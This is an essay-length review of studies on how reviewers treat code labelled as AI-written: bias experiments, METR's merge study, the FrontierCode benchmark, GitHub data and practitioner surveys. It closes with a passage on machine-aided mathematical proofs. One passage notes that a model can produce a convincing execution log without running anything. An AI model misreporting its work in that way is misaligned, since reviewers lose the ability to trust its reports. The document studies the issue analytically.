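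The comparison between the two labels isn't quite even, because the job title stayed in view at the top of the page next to a photo, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the description of the change. Some reviewers did notice the disclosure, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But Butler and colleagues didn't ask each participant whether they had seen it, and anyone who missed it couldn't have reacted to it.

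*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu at a large Chinese technology company. They showed 1,026 participants identical Python code, attributed to a male or female engineer working with or without AI assistance. Mentioning AI lowered the engineer's rated competence by about 9%, from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, but did not significantly change ratings of the work itself.

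So participants penalized the engineer rather than the code, and part of that penalty may be reasonable. If a tool wrote half of a program, the program is weaker evidence of its author's skill. But this doesn't explain why women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men only 0.41. Participants assumed that women had contributed less to the AI-assisted code than men had (35% against 40%), but the gender difference remained after accounting for that assumption.

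At the Chinese company, participants who used its AI assistant themselves imposed no significant penalty, while those who didn't use it took off 0.90 points. This may explain why the result at Microsoft was different. Only 41% of the Chinese company's engineers had ever tried its assistant, while 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to generate code. The Microsoft data rule out a penalty even half as large as the one found at the Chinese company.

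Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. That is plausible, but the lack of a penalty among users doesn't show that using an assistant would make a sceptical reviewer more lenient. Engineers choose whether to use one, and those who already think well of AI are presumably more likely to do so.

*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. Schilke and Reimann expect this loss of trust to last. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann say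 that a positive attitude toward technology reduced the effect, but they found no sign that familiarity with AI or frequent use did.

Their tasks involved writing, analysis and art, and the main outcome was trust in a person, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with errors. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the drop to a sense that the person is working in an unusual way, less committed to the job and less authentic. A maintainer might reasonably care about commitment, because an uncommitted contributor may not come back to fix what breaks. But a maintainer who trusts the contributor less may still judge the patch correctly.

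An older experiment tested actual decisions to accept or reject code. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recruited 37 computer science students to review 60 real pull requests, all written by people, while in a brain scanner. Each pull request appeared for 25 seconds, after a picture of its supposed author. The picture showed a man, a woman or, for an automated repair tool, a computer.

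| Supposed author | Accepted | Average review time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

In this experiment, the students accepted patches labelled as machine-written least often, but the rate was less than two percentage points below that for patches labelled as written by men. With about 574 decisions per label, a gap that small could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues tested all three labels together, and most of the difference they found comes from the higher acceptance rate for patches labelled as written by women. Later papers nonetheless cite the experiment as showing that reviewers reject machine-labelled patches more often than human-labelled ones.

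The students' comments are better evidence of a bias against machines. Afterwards, they described the machine's changes as worse in 23 remarks and as better in 8. One student found the machine's code more confusing and harder to read.

A newer experiment had reviewers choose between two patches for the same security flaw, both written by AI models. The reviewers knew only that both patches were plausible. After they had chosen, the researchers told them who had supposedly written the patches and asked them to choose again. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes the result as a bias toward "the idea of human authorship", since no person had written either patch. With this design, differences in the code can't explain a changed choice. But asking reviewers to choose again right after giving them a label may suggest that the label should matter.

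### What reviewers do with other information about authors

Reviewers responded to authors' identities long before anyone disclosed AI use. Butler and colleagues summarize a study by Terrell and colleagues of pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was not visible, and less often when it was. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and women who show their gender on a profile may differ in other ways from those who don't.

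Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined more than two million code reviews at Google. Women, older engineers and engineers who weren't White received more pushback from reviewers, even after the researchers allowed for seniority and length of service. Senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of heavy pushback than junior ones.

The gap between senior and junior engineers could arise because senior engineers write better code or because reviewers go easier on them. Records of real reviews can't fully separate these explanations, but an experiment with identical code can. Butler and colleagues converted the Google result to the same scale as their own and got a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.178 from changing only the job title. Bias could therefore account for about a third of the gap. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate because pushback in a real review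 differs from a rating on a form.

Professional experience may make reviewers more sensitive to rank. In an experiment by Yabesi and colleagues, the author's seniority didn't affect how university students rated the code, though it did affect how long they spent on it. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals respond more to job titles because they work in a hierarchy every day.

Reviewers may also be unaware of what they look at. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so. Telling reviewers to ignore a cue probably won't be enough if they don't know they are taking it in.

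### More time

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Programmers had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. In some files, the researchers labelled one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

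Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the AI label. The effect was negligible for short, simple passages and grew with complexity. On a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps usually mean close, line-by-line reading, and long ones mean skimming. The label had no credible effect on jump length. Many participants said they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, and they did spend longer looking at it, but their eyes moved through it in much the same way as through the other code.

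The length of eye movements is only an indirect measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a difficult condition twice makes the same short jumps as one who reads it once, but may understand it better. Khojah and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, but a reviewer who has just spotted a bug is also likely to keep looking at it.

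Some of the extra time may also have come from using the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the code did what the prompt had asked. Others read the prompt first to learn what the code was for. A programmer's note explaining the code's purpose might have had a similar effect.

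A label can also change what reviewers look at without making them spend longer on the review. According to Khojah and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. This could be sensible if someone else wrote the tests, but unwise if the same machine did, since the tests may contain the same mistake about what the code should do.

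### More bugs found

None of these experiments shows whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they know that AI wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed and didn't score which faults each person found. In the Microsoft experiment, three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Butler and colleagues found that the AI label didn't affect the number of comments reviewers made, but they didn't measure whether a comment identified a bug.

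Two other experiments address the question more directly, but their results differ. In 2024, Tang and colleagues observed 28 developers as they checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the developers could not reliably recognize AI-generated code without being told. When they knew that AI had generated the code, they searched and verified more and were better at repairing it.

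In the other experiment, summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI system as its author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

The different tasks may explain the different results. Someone repairing a program has to find the fault and can use a warning to decide where to look, whereas someone deciding whether to accept a revision can act on a general impression. If so, a label would help most when reviewers have the time and tools to follow it up. This is a guess, because one experiment had only 28 participants and a null result in the other doesn't exclude a small benefit.

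A good experiment would have to include correct code as well as faulty code, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bug. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 patches are faulty. Without a label, reviewers reject 10 of the faulty patches and 8 of the 80 sound ones. A label might have either of these effects:

| | Faulty patches rejected | Sound patches rejected | Share of accepted patches that are faulty |
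|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 12.2% |
| Label makes reviewers harsher | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 9.7% |
| Label makes reviewers more perceptive | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 7.7% |

Both kinds of reviewer catch four more faulty patches when they see the label, but the harsher ones also reject 16 more sound patches. An experiment that used only faulty code couldn't distinguish between them. An experiment that recorded only rejections, without establishing which patches were faulty, could make prejudice look like more careful reviewing.

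If reviewers normally find half of the planted bugs and a label raised this to 60%, about 390 reviews under each label would usually be enough to detect the change. Butler and colleagues already have 1,341 reviews of code with planted bugs, or roughly 670 under each label. Scoring the comments in those reviews might answer the question without recruiting more engineers.

### Is it a mistake to treat identical code differently?

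When a reviewer gives the same code a lower mark because of a label that researchers assigned at random, the label has misled the reviewer. But this doesn't settle whether reviewers should take extra care with AI-written code at work, where labels aren't assigned at random.

Suppose AI-written patches at one workplace contained serious bugs twice as often as human-written ones. Because reviewers miss some bugs, the AI-written patches would still be riskier after the same review, so a reviewer there would have good reason to worry more about them. If that reviewer then joined an experiment that labeled patches at random, the same extra worry would produce a measurable bias against the patches labeled as AI-written.

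By the same reasoning, equal ratings don't show that equal treatment is right. If AI-assisted code at Microsoft did contain more bugs, engineers who ignored the label would be ignoring useful information. Whether equal treatment is right depends on how often real AI-written code is faulty, and an experiment with fixed code can't measure that because the researchers choose the code.

Whether reviewers should consider who wrote the code also depends on what they are rating. They can judge readability from the code itself, so it is hard to defend rating the same code as less readable when it has a junior engineer's name on it. But a security flaw may stay hidden until someone attacks the program, so even a reviewer who has read every line could have some reason to consider the author, if the author's background predicts such flaws.

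The women in the Chinese experiment have a stronger complaint, because their penalty was twice the men's. Even if AI assistance were a good reason to think less of an engineer's skill, it would have to be a much better reason for women than for men to justify that difference, and Gai and colleagues offer no evidence that it is. Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that senior male engineers who had not adopted AI themselves imposed the penalty most often.

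### Trusting AI code too much

Reviewers may also accept AI-written code too easily because of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine's output without checking it enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how this bias affects people who review AI-written pull requests, especially those with less experience. An early hint that experience matters comes from research cited by Huang and colleagues, in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept them.

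In interviews, Khojah's participants expressed both trust and distrust. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right and expected quality problems instead. This participant said they gave AI-labelled code little attention unless they had time to spare, although the eye tracker recorded more time on it. One software developer thought, on the contrary, that AI-generated code might pass the usual automatic checks and still be logically wrong.

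The same label thus led these two reviewers to look for different kinds of error. Twelve of the 32 participants changed their criteria for AI-labelled code, and what they looked for depended largely on how much they trusted AI. The label gave them no information about which errors that tool made. Khojah and colleagues note that companies often ask for extra care with AI-generated code in their policies without saying what reviewers should do, so engineers have to improvise.

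Polished code may get too much trust when it has no label. One game developer told the researchers that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, because someone went to the effort of writing it, but the same complexity from an AI system looked suspicious. A reviewer who can't recognize unlabeled AI-written code may assume that a person thought the complexity through. Klowden and Tao warn about the same mistake in mathematics, where readers use polish as a sign of understanding.

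The experiment with 385 developers suggests that this trust is not specific to AI. Complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions, but the results did not support an effect of the label. Projects might therefore keep out more incorrect code by limiting the size and complexity of every change than by labelling the AI-written ones.

Labels may also stop working as AI use spreads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. The developers in Tang's study learned in a laboratory that AI had written the code, which was presumably new information to them. A programmer who sees the same label on forty pull requests a week might not respond as they did.

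### Hiding the author from the reviewer

If irrelevant details about authors distort reviews, one remedy is *anonymous review*, in which the reviewer sees the change and its explanation but not who wrote it. For AI, Gai suggests either removing the "AI-generated" label or finding a way to make it a mark of approval. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, whom HR Reporter also interviewed, thinks people should keep disclosing AI use for now, though she expects that disclosure may become unnecessary once AI is everywhere.

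The evidence for hiding job titles and photos from reviewers is fairly good. At Microsoft, a senior title changed the ratings of identical code, even for qualities reviewers could see for themselves. The results on gender and race at Google are consistent with this, although they come from real reviews, in which the code also varied. Hiding photos also removes no information about whether the code is correct.

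Hiding the author also has costs. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a change can't use that person's track record, and may find it harder to judge whether anyone will be around to fix the change later. The reviewer also won't know when the author is a junior engineer, who may benefit from a fuller explanation than a senior colleague would get. On a small team, people will often guess the author anyway from what the change is about.

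The case for hiding AI use is weaker. Tang's developers repaired AI-generated code better when they knew where it came from, and the Microsoft engineers didn't rate anyone lower for disclosing it. Hiding it would be easy, since Tang's developers were bad at recognizing AI-generated code without being told. At a company where the label does hurt people's reputations, as it did in China, hiding it would protect them and remove a reason to lie about it, but reviewers might miss bugs that the label would have prompted them to look for.

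A review tool could hide details about the programmer, such as their title and photo, and show how the change was made, including which parts a model generated, what the prompt was, who edited the result and who wrote the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording origin in enough detail to be useful for the decision at hand, because a single pull request may mix human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. A reviewer who saw only the word "AI" at the top would not know which of these to read most closely.

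Reviewers could also give a first verdict before they see anything about the author, as in the security patch experiment, and then revise it after learning who or what wrote the code. Knowing that AI wrote a function is useful if it helps the reviewer find a real bug. If the reviewer lowers the mark but can't point to anything in the code or name a further test to run, a colleague can ask why.

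## Does AI-written code that passes its tests need more review than human code?

The label experiments can't show whether AI-written code is worse. A direct test would be to give maintainers real patches from people and from AI models, hide who wrote each one, and count how many of each they accept.

### Would maintainers merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes close to testing this question. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the AI patches that passed.

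Some of these patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but others worked and were only badly written, so half is not the error rate.

METR also mixed in 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by counting a 68% acceptance rate as 100%, which gives its figure of about half. Before that adjustment, the maintainers had accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed their tests.

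The human patches did better, but METR points out that the conditions were different. Each model had one attempt, whereas a person usually submits a draft, gets comments and revises it, and METR used only the final human versions. Suppose maintainers would accept half of all human first drafts and send the rest back for revision. A maintainer has approved every merged patch, so merged human patches would do better than AI first drafts even if the human and AI first drafts were equally good.

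Other conditions favored the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it removed stray debugging files from the AI patches. The human baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that passing these tests didn't make a patch ready to merge, but weak evidence that human first drafts would have done better. It is also dated, since the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the faults were already changing among the five models METR used. Maintainers accepted about as many patches from Claude Opus 4 as from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were patches that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

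These changes were also small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks for which the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. METR thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may partly explain its 2025 finding that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

### What a FrontierCode score means

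Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge a change. Their company, Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, asked open-source developers to write tasks for projects they maintain. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They also listed what a solution would need and marked some requirements as blockers, meaning they wouldn't merge a solution that failed to meet them.

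One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output looks right, so a test of it would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen.

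In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that clears them all earns points for other qualities, such as readability, up to a maximum of 100%. Fable must therefore have cleared every blocker at least 49.1% of the time, or about 61% if its passing solutions averaged 80% of the points. Tests and AI graders applied the maintainers' criteria, and a maintainer looking at the finished change might disagree with their verdict.

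Lu and colleagues scored only AI models, so we can't tell from their results how programmers would do with the same short instructions. They would probably lose points too. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases the original had missed. A merged change that differs from the reference wouldn't necessarily fail, but a change can clearly be good enough for a real project without earning a perfect score.

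The models also differ a lot. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On the new version, Kimi K3 fell to 17.7%, which widened the gap between them from about 10 points to about 28. A maintainer who knows only that AI wrote a patch therefore knows little about its likely quality.

### What happens to real pull requests

Records from real projects cover far more code than these experiments but are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from AI agents and from people on GitHub. Projects merged the agents' pull requests several times faster and discussed them less, even per line of code. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

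In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to nearly the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. But Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more AI work and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects began requiring reviews while each reviewer put less effort into them.

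Some of these results depend on definitions. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

The evidence on acceptance rates is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and another in which projects accepted those from Claude and Codex more often. Studies also disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. AI-generated code could still be merged faster overall if many easy changes go through with little discussion.

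Such contradictions can arise when agents and people work on different tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that maintainers accept 95% of documentation fixes from either group, but 60% of human changes to core code and 50% of AI changes to it. If agents submit 80 documentation fixes and 20 core changes, maintainers accept 86 of the 100. If people submit 20 documentation fixes and 80 core changes, maintainers accept 67. The agents have a much higher overall acceptance rate, although they did no better on documentation and worse on core code.

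Merge time also depends on the submitter's experience and the project. A senior maintainer who runs an agent on their own project can merge the result within minutes, while a stranger using the same agent may wait for weeks. Projects that welcome agents may merge all contributions faster. A fair comparison would match the type of task, the person responsible and the project.

Merge records also don't show whether merging was a good idea. Later reverts and security fixes would show more, but they depend partly on how carefully a project reviews. A project that reviews lightly will merge more faulty changes and have more to revert, even if the patches it receives are no worse than other projects'.

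*Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment tested people writing code with help, so it doesn't give a fault rate for patches that today's agents write and a maintainer then reviews. Maintainers miss security flaws too. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, one of its auditing agents found a vulnerability in a project's own solution.

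### What reviewers say they do differently

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they need more evidence before approving an AI-written one, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less. Their answers to more specific questions show what changes:

| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
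|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behavior are what usually persuades them to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what usually persuades them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block a change if they couldn't verify one part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They run or inspect the tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| They rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
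| They ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Unclear ownership would make them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents run the tests more often when code is AI-written, but they are less willing to approve a change based on the results. These findings are consistent, because a reviewer can learn a lot from running a test and still doubt that it covers the right behavior.

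Respondents named an average of 2.90 methods for checking difficult logic in AI-written code and 3.03 for human code, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking experiment found that reviewers who said they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly moved through it in much the same way. One survey question was what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. That wording encourages complaints, but about 30% of those who answered didn't describe the changes as harder.

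*Who Pays the Review Cost?* comes from the same team and also has 239 respondents from 31 countries, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. It adds that reviewers did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change outright. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

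The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when these are missing. A correct change can still be very hard to review, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author explains what it does and which parts are uncertain.

### When nobody can explain the design

Imagine a patch that makes a program retry a failed payment three times and then give up. If a person chose three because the bank locks the account after a fourth retry, the reviewer can ask why and check the answer against the bank's documentation. If a model produced the number and the contributor never thought about it, nobody can explain the choice. The reviewer then has to work out what limit the program needs and look for anything else that depends on it before deciding whether three is right.

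Having to work out what a patch is for takes longer, and it can also make the review less accurate. The easiest place to look is the patch itself, but a reviewer who infers from the code that the program should retry three times won't notice if that number is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues call this problem "code opacity". They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners about AI and code review, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of causes and effects from the labels, largely by hand. In their theory, lost intent makes review slower, less effective and more discouraging. It can also cause problems after the merge, because a team will find it harder to repair code it never understood.

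The contributor could ask the model to explain the code, but an explanation written afterwards may sound plausible and have no connection to why the code was written that way. Some survey respondents said that explanations of AI-written changes left them less certain. An explanation helps most when the reviewer can check it against something else, such as the bank's rule.

Sometimes no one can explain the intent behind human-written code either, because its author copied it from the internet, forgot why they chose a number, or left the project. And a programmer who carefully designed a change and had a model write it out can explain the decisions behind it.

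The survey suggests that reviewers recognize this. When asked what would help them review efficiently, 12.6% chose a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes and 13.8% chose one for human changes. But 33.9% wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" with AI-written code, compared with 16.3% with human code. They seem to want someone who understands the change, which a name alone doesn't guarantee.

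It is still uncertain how much lost intent affects the number of bugs reviewers miss. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a proposal to test, and some of their sources are companies that sell review tools. A simple test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty patch, show only one group the author's reasons, and count the faults each group finds.

### More checking or different checking?

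A reviewer who reads a patch twice is doing more checking. A reviewer who runs it on unusual inputs instead is doing different checking.

Of the 158 survey respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, such as unwritten rules or existing components, compared with 29.1% who mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. FrontierCode 2.0 tests for one result of missing context, a patch that fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug in a similar place nearby. The remaining bug is in code the patch doesn't touch, so the reviewer has to search the rest of the project to find it.

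Tests also need a different kind of attention. FrontierCode checks a patch's new tests by running them on the old, broken code. A test that passes there gives no evidence that the fix works. A test can also fail there for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet, so somebody still has to read it. FrontierCode's task writers also try to get deliberately incomplete solutions past their own criteria. A reviewer could similarly delete an important condition from the patch and see whether any test fails.

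Reviewers can also ask for evidence that the code ran, such as benchmark results, output from before and after the change, or logs. Some respondents wanted confirmation that someone had run the examples in an AI-written change. Logs from the project's own machines are better evidence than logs pasted into a pull request, because a model can produce a convincing log without running anything.

Smaller changes make all of this easier. In the survey, 57.7% of respondents said size affects their initial trust in AI-written changes, compared with 45.0% for human ones. But small pull requests aren't a remedy only for AI-written code. Slightly fewer respondents chose small, staged pull requests to speed up review of AI-written code (33.5%) than of human code (40.2%), although this difference could be due to chance. Splitting a change can also hide a fault that appears only when the parts run together.

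Checking AI-written code differently has drawbacks even when it takes no more time in total. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how long they spend on each, with 1 as the longest. With AI-written code, running the program rose from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback fell from 5.25 to 6.06. Weighing design choices also fell. Feedback is one of the main ways programmers learn a project's conventions. Giving design less attention looks especially risky, because 27.2% of the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve complained of needless complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain.

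### Do size and risk predict trouble better than authorship?

Most of these checks would improve the review of human code too, which is the main argument against tying them to authorship. A reviewer can judge a change's size, the quality of its tests and the harm it could do without knowing who wrote it. If those facts predict problems better than authorship does, a rule based on authorship will make reviewers focus on the wrong changes.

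Some evidence suggests that a change's size, complexity and tests affect review more consistently than whether AI wrote it. Agarwal and colleagues describe size as an established influence, with larger pull requests causing more friction and merging less often, whereas studies disagree about whether AI or human changes are accepted more often. In the experiment with 385 developers, participants accepted incorrect code more often when it was complex, but the results did not support an effect of the AI label. Survey respondents also said they would stop reviewing human and AI-written code for similar technical reasons, with 47.7% naming weak or missing tests for human code and 46.9% for AI-written code.

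Practitioners also raise the problem of delay. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, requiring human approval only for risky changes shortens the wait for review, while requiring it for every change lengthens the wait. A rule that every AI-written change needs extra review would also lengthen the wait wherever agents write most of the code.

But a change's size and test results don't explain all of the risk. METR's patches were for bugs that people had fixed in about 17 lines on average, yet maintainers wouldn't have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Friction and merge rates are also poor measures of risk, since a large change may take longer to merge because it takes longer to read. And a reviewer may need to know who or what wrote the tests to judge how good they are.

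A better study would take changes of the same kind from the same projects, predict later reverts and security faults from risk, size and test quality, and then check whether knowing if a person or an AI wrote each change improved the prediction. Authorship could predict these problems on its own but add nothing to the other factors, for example if agents wrote larger patches. Reviewers could then look at the size of a patch and ignore who wrote it.

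On present evidence, a reviewer has good reason to spend longer on a human-written one-line change to a login check than on an AI-written page of documentation. If two login changes are the same size and have equally good tests, the reviewer has only a weak reason to spend longer on the AI-written one, but a better reason to ask, before starting, whether the person who submitted it can explain how it works.

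## What do referees look for besides correctness?

A referee may reject a paper because its theorem is dull or its explanation is too poor to learn from, even if a kernel has accepted the proof and an expert has confirmed that the formal statement means what the paper says. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg cite several studies suggesting that referees often don't check correctness thoroughly, if they check it at all.

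Some mathematicians and philosophers think AI-made proofs fall short in these other ways even when they are correct. We can test each objection by asking whether it would also apply to an equally unreadable proof written by a person. If it would, it supports a standard of readability for everyone, not a special rule for AI.

### How theorems come to be believed

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the classic argument for human readers in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Some computer scientists at the time hoped to give programs formal proofs of correctness, as if they were theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that mathematicians don't come to believe even theorems through formal proofs. A mathematician explains a new proof to a colleague at a blackboard. If it survives that, it goes to referees and then to readers, who gradually gain confidence in it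 as they restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. Hardly anyone understood Paul Cohen's technique of forcing when he introduced it in 1964, but others connected it with more familiar ideas, and by 1979 graduate students were routinely learning it.

De Millo and colleagues thought formal verifications would get none of this attention. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the verification, simplify it or borrow from it, so the programmer would have to take it on faith. They also predicted that the message would never appear for real programs.

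That prediction was wrong. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) lists compilers and parts of operating systems that have been verified. But people still don't read long formal proofs.

Several readers replied in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness shouldn't be decided by "a general election". Another letter, which Asperti and colleagues attribute to W. D. Maurer, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because programmers trust the compiler. Maurer wanted formal checking to come after people had understood a proof informally, so it would add to the social process instead of replacing it.

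The social process also lets errors through, as De Millo and colleagues' own examples show. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. American and Japanese topologists once reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. De Millo and colleagues conclude that mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. That was true in 1979, when hardly anyone had the tools to find errors with formal logic. Someone trying to formalize Kempe's argument today would get stuck at the faulty step.

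The process also depends on people being interested in the theorem. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year, most of which are ignored. Reading and reuse can give people great confidence in a famous theorem, but they add little confidence in an ordinary one, whoever proved it.

Formal proofs have also turned out to be easier to reuse than De Millo and colleagues expected. They saw no reason to think a verification could carry over even to a program that differed by one line. But a commenter on the blog post *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) relays an example from Terence Tao, whose group had formalized a new proof in combinatorics. When someone suggested an improvement to an early step, the group used the formal version to derive a stronger final result at once.

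The only part of the 1979 argument that still holds is that people gain little from a proof they can't read. That applies equally to a 600-page handwritten proof that every reader abandons halfway.

### The four-color theorem

Mathematicians had to decide how to treat machine-aided proofs long before language models. In *Every planar map is four colorable, I* and a companion paper, Appel and Haken (1977) finally proved the four color theorem, which Kempe had claimed to prove. They drew up a list of map fragments and showed that every map must contain at least one of them, but that a smallest map needing five colors could contain none. So no map needs five colors, because if any did, one of them would be the smallest.

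The two halves of the proof needed different kinds of checking. According to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, the list had 1,834 fragments, later cut to 1,482, and computers took over a thousand hours to rule them out one by one. Different programs on different computers repeated that work. The argument that every map contains a listed fragment took up more than 400 pages, which people had to check by hand. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the whole proof without a computer, and suggested that the theorem might be of a new type with no traditional proof.

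The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the four-color theorem. As Tanswell and Berg summarize his view, a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their argument with what amounted to an experiment on a computer. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that traditional proofs also rely on the observation that people did the calculations correctly.

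Tymoczko's standard of surveyability would exclude some human work too. Asperti and colleagues say that about a hundred authors wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over 500 articles and more than 10,000 pages. No one person could survey it, and mathematicians who worked on it believed that it contained many errors, all small enough to fix. Mathematicians accepted it anyway. Surveyability therefore concerns a proof's length and complexity, and mathematicians have waived it for proofs written by people.

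### The Kepler conjecture

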